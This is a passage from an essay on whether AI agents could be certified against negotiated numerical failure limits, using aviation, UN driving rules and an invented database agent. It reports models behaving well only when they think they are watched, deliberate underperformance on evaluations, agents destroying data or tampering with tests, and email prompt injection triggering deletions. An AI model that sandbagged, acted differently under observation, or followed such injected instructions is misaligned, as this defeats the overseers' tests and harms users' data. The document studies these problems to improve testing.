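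These models are now old, and the newer evidence is mostly examples. OpenAI has published extracts in which an experimental model reasons about whether anyone is monitoring it. In one, the instructions forbade using code for intermediate calculations. The model considered using it anyway, concluded that inspectors would be able to see the code running, and obeyed. That reason for obeying would not apply if the model believed nobody could look. Selected extracts like this one don't show how common such reasoning is.

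Developers of the strongest models now include the problem in their safety assessments. The weapons-risk assessment in Google's October report has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Underperformance would matter most for a capability threshold in this area, because a dangerous model could look too weak to need safeguards.

A test of whether a model cheats is less useful if the model can recognize it, and this is one issue in a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI took some difficult hacking problems and hid a second answer in the surrounding test software, so that a model could cheat by taking it. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the result is doubtful partly because a model that suspects a trap won't cheat, whatever it would do elsewhere. The critic can't show that this happened, and says only that faking can't be ruled out. But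 OpenAI has called Astra the most aligned model available, and *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on its safety documentation, asks how the company defines that and points to severe problems with monitoring the model.

Some arithmetic shows how much may depend on this. If a model recognises a share $a$ of the tests and never misbehaves in those, and its true failure rate when it suspects nothing is $p$, then

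$$\text{measured failure rate}=(1-a)\,p$$

Suppose a model recognises a fraction $a$ of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. If $a=0.9$, a model that fails once in 100 tasks will appear to fail once in 1,000, and 3,000 clean trials provide only as much evidence as 300 trials it didn't recognise as tests. These numbers are invented, and perfect behaviour is a worst-case assumption. Running more trials of the same kind doesn't help unless the tester knows $a$, and nobody has a reliable way to measure it, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

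Testers can make $a$ smaller by building tests from records of real work instead of invented scenarios. This should help for ordinary tasks, but it is much harder to do for the situations people worry about most, because real records contain few of them and testers have to invent the rest.

### Watching after release

Real use is the only setting that can't be a test, so a developer can use it to check test results. The developer can monitor for harmful actions in real use and compare their rate with the rate in testing. A large gap is a sign that the test was wrong. Selective reporting, a misleading measure or a model that recognised the test would each produce such a gap.

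Public data for such a comparison is poor so far. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving, drawn from programmers' bug reports and discussion sites.

| Harm | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Minor, with a recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
| Significant, with a real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
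| Severe, meaning irreversible or critical | 121 | 3.4% |
| Unrated | 27 | 0.7% |

Overeagerness is the largest category, with 1,566 of the reports, and destructive actions appear in 622. Only 45 involve tampering with tests, but that count is a poor measure of how often tampering happens, because a user who sees every test pass has no reason to complain.

Nobody has verified these reports, and an AI model assigned the categories. The collection also includes no count of the tasks that went well, so 121 severe incidents could mean a high failure rate or a low one. The 3.4 percent is a share of complaints, not tasks, so it isn't comparable to a failure rate from a laboratory test.

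A company that runs the agents has the missing count in its own records. It could estimate the failure rate by checking a random sample of completed tasks, including ones that nobody complained about. To establish the same limit, the sample would need about as many tasks as a test before release, and somebody would have to read customers' work to judge it. If an agent handles a million tasks a day, 3,000 are easy to find. But if the true failure rate is one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, about 10,000 tasks will have gone wrong on the first day, and correcting the estimate will not restore a customer's lost database.

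## 2026: could a negotiated number gate an AI agent?

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose setting a maximum failure rate for an AI system in advance and requiring the system to meet it before release. They use aircraft certification as a model for setting this number, which is missing from AI laws.

### A limit first, then a test

In the first stage of Levy and Perl's procedure, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, $\delta$, and the operating domain, which is the range of inputs the limit applies to, including variations in wording, formatting or sensor noise. They compare $\delta$ to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some people will still die at legal speeds. They think engineers can't derive such a figure and developers shouldn't choose it.

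In the second stage, the developer tests the system. It passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than $\delta$. The test doesn't require access to the system's internals. Because the limit and the domain are public, others can repeat the test and overturn the certificate.

The testing method comes from earlier work on neural networks that classify their inputs, such as images. Starting from one picture of a pedestrian, a program makes many slightly altered copies and records how strongly the network favours the likeliest wrong answer for each. The method assumes that these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), if necessary after a mathematical transformation, and a standard statistical test checks this. If the scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a score above $c$ counts as a failure, then

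$$P(\text{failure})\approx 1-\Phi\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given point. The program repeats this for many pictures and averages the results.

This lets a tester estimate the rate of failures too rare to observe. If the scores average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and failure begins at 0.5, the formula gives about one failure in 32,000 copies. A tester who made 1,000 copies would probably have seen none. But the estimate then depends on a part of the curve where the tester has no data, and a distribution that looks normal in the middle can still have far more extreme values than a normal one.

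For language models, the assumption often fails. Levy and Perl report that random typing errors in the input frequently produce scores that aren't normally distributed even after the transformation. In two cases where researchers could count every possibility, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true value. That error is small for a system that fails on about 6 percent of inputs, but it is 170 times a limit of one in 100,000.

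As one remedy, they suggest testing a related kind of variation for which the assumption holds, such as replacing words with synonyms. The certificate would then be mathematically sound, but it would not cover the typing errors customers make.

Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an emergency braking system whose camera has to recognise pedestrians. They take $\delta=10^{-9}$ per hour from aviation and divide it between glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. Suppose that glare affects 5 percent of driving time, scratches 1 percent and noise all of it. One possible division, with invented figures, is

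$$0.05\,(6\times10^{-9})+0.01\,(2\times10^{-8})+1\,(5\times10^{-10})=10^{-9}.$$

This is a demonstration on paper, with no measured failure rate or sample size, and the sample size is where it would run into trouble. Levy and Perl allow for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the true average. To be 99 percent confident that the true rate is at most $t$ above the measured one, a tester needs

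$$n=\frac{\ln 100}{2t^2}$$

pictures. For $t=10^{-9}$, that is more than two billion billion. Even for $t=0.001$ it is 2.3 million, whereas a tester who simply counted clean trials could rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with about 4,600. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative.

An agent's failure is also usually a series of actions rather than a wrong label with a confidence score, so there is no obvious quantity to measure with the bell-curve method. But the two-stage procedure doesn't depend on that method. An authority could set the limit and the domain, and testers could count trials without a failure instead.

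### Safety arguments instead of a limit

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, favour a different tradition, the safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. The developer starts the argument before building the system and keeps revising it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn such arguments into "hard standards", which they consider too rigid for a document that should change with the system.

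They also object to relying on tests at release. They argue that aeroplanes are safe because engineers reduced the dangers at every stage of development, and that crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. For an AI model, the earlier stages include choosing the training data and deciding whether a new design is too risky to build.

British safety regulation uses the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A developer must keep reducing a risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. Suppose an agent destroys data once in 100,000 tasks, exactly the permitted rate, and an extra backup costing a few hundred dollars a month would cut that to one in a million. A fixed limit gives the developer no reason to buy the backup, but this principle would probably require it.

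The weakness is that somebody has to judge what is grossly disproportionate, and Feakins and colleagues leave this to the "risk owner", who may also be paying for the precaution. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They also suggest the principle for catastrophes so severe that even a negligible probability looks unacceptable. But if the harm is effectively infinite, no precaution is disproportionate, so the principle gives no stopping point either.

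A regulator could use both approaches, with a limit that no agent may exceed and a duty to go below it where that is cheap.

### Numbers for a "competent and careful" driver

Road vehicles offer a closer precedent than aircraft for putting numbers on ordinary human care. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without driver input. It came into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN treaty record. A later version with amendments, published by the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the maximum speed at 130 km/h. The system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" or be riskier than a competently and carefully driven car.

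An annex offers two simulated drivers as guidance on which collisions count as preventable. The first treats another car as cutting in once it is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the danger, then 0.75 seconds to start braking and 0.6 seconds to reach nearly full braking, at 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. If the simulated driver would have avoided the collision, the automated car should avoid it too.

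By these figures, if a car is travelling at 60 km/h and another moves in front of it at 30 km/h, the simulated driver needs a gap of about 16.5 metres to avoid a collision. With a gap of 18 metres, a crash would count against the manufacturer. If the simulated driver took a third of a second longer to react, the necessary gap would be 19.3 metres, and the same crash would count as unpreventable. Assuming a slower reaction therefore makes the test easier to pass.

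Governments and companies both tried to influence such figures. The documents listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* include a Japanese proposal for cut-in thresholds and industry feedback on deceleration thresholds, both from January 2020. In July 2021, carmakers and their suppliers submitted a paper on their "concerns with proposed ALKS performance model", according to GlobalAutoRegs. (ALKS stands for automated lane keeping system.)

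Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared the simulated drivers with real ones. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes, recorded in volunteers' cars in the US, in which another car cut in. They removed the human driver's braking from each reconstruction and let the simulated drivers respond instead. The first generally braked later than the human drivers had and crashed in three of the 38. The second, which is supposed to anticipate danger and brake in proportion to it, generally braked much earlier than the humans.

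The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first simulated driver, because the sample contained only people who had avoided a crash by braking. But the regulation is supposed to describe a competent driver, so people who avoided a crash are still a relevant comparison. Olleja and colleagues also note that the regulation gives no source or reason for the first driver's values. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) adds that the regulation's simplified traffic situations also affect the results, to a degree that depends on the situation, the simulated driver and the test criteria.

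The next set of UN rules, which covers fully automated driving, relies less on such numbers. Governments adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). An automated car must still drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, 2026). But the rules rely more on audited safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" (meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced*). The law firm Sidley likewise contrasts the safety case with a single "bright-line performance metric" (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

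This counts against numerical gates for open-ended agents. Regulation 157 could describe its task with three situations: a car cutting in, a car moving out to reveal an obstacle, and a car braking ahead. Nobody could list all driving situations so briefly. Even the definitions are hard to settle. In May 2026 the experts discussed whether "other road users" should include animals, and some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. China's representative said its national rules would add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), so some governments still want more than a general argument.

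### An invented example: the database agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to correct and merge its customer records. The agent completes 1,000 tasks a week and can write to the database. The company's rule is that the agent must not destroy data without permission. This example and its figures are invented. To turn the rule into a numerical gate, the negotiators agree on the following.

| Item | Definition |
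|---|---|
| Permission | The person responsible for the records has asked for this change |
| Harm | A deletion or overwriting of records without permission that the company cannot reverse within 24 hours |
| Precursor | The agent sends a destructive command, such as deleting a table or overwriting records in bulk, without confirmed permission |
| Task sample | Tasks that an outside tester draws at random from the last three months of logs and runs on a copy of the database |
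| Approval step | Separate software holds every destructive command until a member of staff has checked for permission |
| Limit | One harm per 100,000 tasks |

At 1,000 tasks a week, the limit allows about one loss every two years. Under the $3/n$ rule, the tester needs about 300,000 tasks without a loss to show directly that the agent meets the limit. Computers could run that many in a few days, but the company takes almost six years to generate 300,000 real tasks, and rerunning old ones provides less evidence.

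The precursor offers a shortcut. If the agent can cause harm only after sending a destructive command without permission, then

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{precursor})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{precursor}).$$

The tester can bound each factor separately. With 6,000 tasks and no precursor, the first factor is at most 3/6,000, or one in 2,000. With 150 precursors and no harm, the second is at most 3/150, or 2 percent. Multiplied together, they give the limit:

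$$\frac{1}{2{,}000}\times 0.02=\frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

Each bound has 95 percent confidence, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10 percent, leaving about 90 percent confidence in both together. To raise that to 95 percent, the tester would need roughly 7,400 clean tasks and 185 harmless precursors, still far fewer than 300,000.

But those 150 precursors can't come from the 6,000 tasks, which must contain none. An agent that produced one precursor per 2,000 tasks would need 300,000 tasks to produce 150, exactly the number of tasks the shortcut was supposed to avoid. The tester therefore has to stage the precursors by sending unauthorised destructive commands to a copy of the database and recording whether the approval step or the backups prevent the loss. Weibel and colleagues likewise started their simulated aircraft close together instead of waiting for them to meet.

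Staging also makes it possible to measure the approval step's risk ratio, as researchers did for detect-and-avoid systems. Suppose that 30 of the 150 staged commands cause a permanent loss when the tester switches the step off, because the backups fail, and none do when it is on. The ratio is then at most about

$$\frac{0.02}{0.20}=0.1$$

if the 20 percent is accurate, so the step removes at least 90 percent of the risk.

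### What aviation gets from physics

The shortcut works only if every path to harm passes through the precursor. Two aircraft can't collide without first coming close to each other, but an agent can destroy data in ways that nobody listed. It might change how long the database keeps old records, for example, so that a routine program deletes them overnight. The agent itself would never have sent a destructive command. The full equation is

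$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{precursor})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{precursor})+P(\text{harm without precursor}).$$

If the agent makes this mistake once in 50,000 tasks, the last term alone is twice the limit. A test of 6,000 tasks would have only about an 11 percent chance of including the mistake, and a tester looking only for destructive commands might miss it even then.

Engineers can build something that works a little like geometry by taking away the agent's direct access to the database and sending every change through a gateway, a separate program that permits only listed operations and copies each record before altering it. Aerospace America describes a similar arrangement for aircraft, in which an independent monitor checks an uncertain component's output and switches to a safe fallback if the check fails. This proves only that the system stays within stated bounds under stated assumptions,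 not that the component is right. Somebody would still have to show that the agent has no other way into the database, and a safety case would suit that better than a count of clean tasks.

The probability that a precursor leads to harm also has to stay stable. In the example, backups fail to restore the data after 20 percent of the staged commands. If the reviewers overlook one bad command in ten, the probability of harm per precursor is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 percent, just within the bound. Suppose the reviewers then see hundreds of legitimate requests for every bad one and start approving requests out of habit. If they overlook half the bad ones, harm per precursor rises to 10 percent and the overall rate to one in 20,000, five times the limit, even though the agent hasn't changed.

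If every second request in a test were bad, reviewers would be unusually alert, as Boeing's test pilots were when they knew which failure was coming. The tester should hide the staged commands among ordinary ones, at a realistic rate, over several weeks. Levy and Perl cite research showing that people who oversee fast automated systems tend to trust them too much, so reviewers of AI agents probably often do the same.

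The third condition is a representative sample of tasks. Light aircraft fly much as they did ten years ago, so radar records from 2007 and 2008 could still inform a boundary that RTCA published in 2017. The database agent's work, however, could change as soon as another department starts using it. Defining the domain is harder still for a general-purpose agent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, particularly for systems whose abilities depend on prompts, tools and other software.

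Even a representative average can hide a serious fault. Aerospace America explains that learned models tend to fail systematically on certain kinds of input, whereas mechanical parts often fail at random over time. Suppose the agent destroys every record written in one rare alphabet, and such records come up in one task in 200,000. The agent easily meets the limit, but a customer who uses that alphabet loses data every time. Testers can set separate limits for such groups, but only for the groups they think to check.

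An attacker could hide an instruction in a customer's email that makes the agent attempt deletions in a large share of its tasks, and the bound of one in 2,000 would no longer apply. In the worst case, every task would be a precursor, and the approval step and backups alone would have to keep harm to one in 100,000. Showing that they can would require staging 300,000 commands without causing harm, far too many for human reviewers. Attackers would also look for commands that the tester hadn't staged.

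Levy and Perl explicitly leave attacks out of their certificate. For the database, a better defence would be to bar every account, including the reviewers' own, from erasing any backup less than 30 days old. Engineers can check this rule by inspecting permissions, so it depends less on what attackers try.

### Which agents could qualify

Narrow work lets testers draw a fair sample of tasks, and complete logs let someone other than the developer count the failures. Reversibility matters because the gate depends on an estimate that may be wrong. If the company can restore the data, an agent that shouldn't have passed does less damage before someone notices. The table applies these criteria to some invented agents.

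| Agent | Main difficulty | Would a numerical gate work? |
|---|---|---|
| Merges customer records through a gateway | Reviewers may approve out of habit | Yes |
| Grants refunds of up to $100 | Customers will try to trick it | Yes, combined with a cap on total refunds per day |
| Writes software that engineers check before use | A fault may do harm months later | For some harms, such as deleting files during the work |
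| Manages a person's email and bank account | Open-ended tasks, hostile messages and many kinds of harm | Not for the agent as a whole |
| Does AI research inside a laboratory | Nobody has agreed what to count, and some consequences may be irreversible | No |

An agent would be certified for the job it does, not for the model it runs on. All five agents could run on the same model, but we would learn very little about the fourth from certifying the first, and a company shouldn't be able to advertise otherwise.

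The method suits agents whose failures do relatively little harm, which limits its value. It still covers much ordinary office work, and it gives companies a reason to make more agents qualify by restricting what they can do. For instance, the personal assistant in the fourth row could meet a separate limit on unauthorised payments if all its payments went through a gateway, even though nobody could certify the rest of its behaviour.

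### Who should agree on the number

The developer knows how the model behaves, but the company that uses it knows what is in the database and how good the backups are. The people described in the records also have an interest, because they may lose a medical history or proof of payment without having dealt with the developer. Reviewers should also take part in the negotiation, because their attention is one of the measured quantities and they know how many requests they can check properly in an hour. NASA's drone simulations benefited in the same way from including working air traffic controllers.

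These parties may view the same limit differently. One loss every two years at a single company becomes about 20 a week if 2,000 such companies use the agent. The negotiators should therefore state the expected yearly losses for one company and for all companies combined, and say what happens to the limit if use grows tenfold.

Levy and Perl want public deliberation on acceptable failure rates, after which standards bodies such as IEEE, ISO and EUROCAE would turn the results into technical standards. They concede that AI is entering areas, such as emergency response, that have no accident record and no agreed failure rate. The database example is easier because companies already decide how much to spend on backups. Their past losses from human error would provide a starting point for the limit, though people may reasonably want a stricter one for software that makes the same mistake everywhere.

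A negotiated limit also needs an authority that can refuse a certificate. For business software, that could at first be a large customer or an insurer, because either can refuse to do business with the developer. But neither represents the people the records describe, so a regulator would have to set the minimum standard where losing those records could seriously harm them.

### When a certificate should lapse

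The aviation standard DO-330 covers the software tools that engineers use to build and check aircraft software. A tool's approval carries over to a new project without question only if the tool and the conditions of its use are unchanged. If the conditions differ, the applicant must prove that they are equivalent. If the tool has changed, the applicant must work out which parts of the approval are still valid and renew the rest. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) emphasizes that the approval lapses unless the applicant can show that it still holds. The paper also promotes Zietsman's own framework for AI instructions, but this rule is a good one for agents regardless.

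Regulation 157 has a milder version. A manufacturer must change the software's identification number when an update alters a function the regulation covers, and must report sensor changes to the approval authority for further assessment.

For the database agent, these events should suspend the certificate until somebody has shown that the evidence still applies:

- a new model or new standing instructions;
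- new tools, permissions or sources of data;
- a change to the gateway, the backups or the way reviewers work;
- a shift in the kinds of task the agent handles;
- any permanent loss of data without permission;
- too many precursors in real use.

The last of these needs a number too. At the permitted rate of one in 2,000, a block of 6,000 tasks would contain three precursors on average. Eight or more would occur by chance in only about 1.2 percent of blocks, so eight would be a sensible threshold for suspending the certificate. The company would reach 6,000 tasks in six weeks, and the gateway would count the precursors automatically. A fixed expiry date, perhaps after six months, would guard against changes that nobody had noticed.

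This can work even with frequent updates. If each task takes ten minutes and 1,000 run at once, the 6,000-task test takes an hour, though the tester needs a fresh sample each time. The staged commands take longer because they involve people. Even when only the model has changed, the tester should repeat this part with the new model's own explanations, because it may explain its requests more persuasively and get more bad ones approved.

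US medical regulation has a way to avoid repeating everything after a trivial update. Zietsman describes plans in which a manufacturer tells the Food and Drug Administration in advance what kinds of changes it expects to make to an AI system, and what performance would require a new submission. A developer could do the same for small corrections to an agent's instructions.

A loss at one company should also prompt checks at others, because many customers may use the same model. In April 2026 the carmakers' association OICA proposed a similar arrangement for Regulation 157 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2026). Manufacturers would report critical incidents, and authorities would have 14 days to enter the remedy in a shared database.

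### For and against the gate

A numerical gate can stop a release that everyone involved wants, because a number is much harder to reinterpret under pressure than words are. Anthropic found that it could not tell whether its models had crossed thresholds such as "significantly help", and thousands of recorded close encounters near Washington did not oblige the FAA to act. If the database agent sends an unauthorised deletion command in its 6,000-task test, it fails, and the developer must fix it and restart the test with new tasks. Anyone who wants to relax the limit afterwards must do so openly.

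The gate would also improve agents that don't yet pass it. To get a certificate, the company would have to keep logs, test its backups, restrict the agent's permissions and find out whether its reviewers read what they approve. Those precautions prevent losses even if the estimate of one in 100,000 is wrong.

However, a limit on one harm can distract from the others. An agent that never deletes a record might still send the whole database to a stranger, and its certificate would remain valid. Each extra harm needs its own definition, precursor and tests, and the list of harms is endless for an open-ended agent. The bounds are weaker still for models that can detect tests. A certificate could also help a company limit its liability. Levy and Perl suggest that courts might use the certified failure rate as a benchmark, and a company that met it could argue that it owed its customers nothing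 more.

These objections rule out certifying a general-purpose agent with a single number. They are weaker against a gate for one kind of harm in a restricted job, provided the certificate names the harm and the developer must still take other reasonable precautions. The database agent would need a written argument that the gateway covers every route to the data, and test results would support only the parts of that argument that a tester can count.
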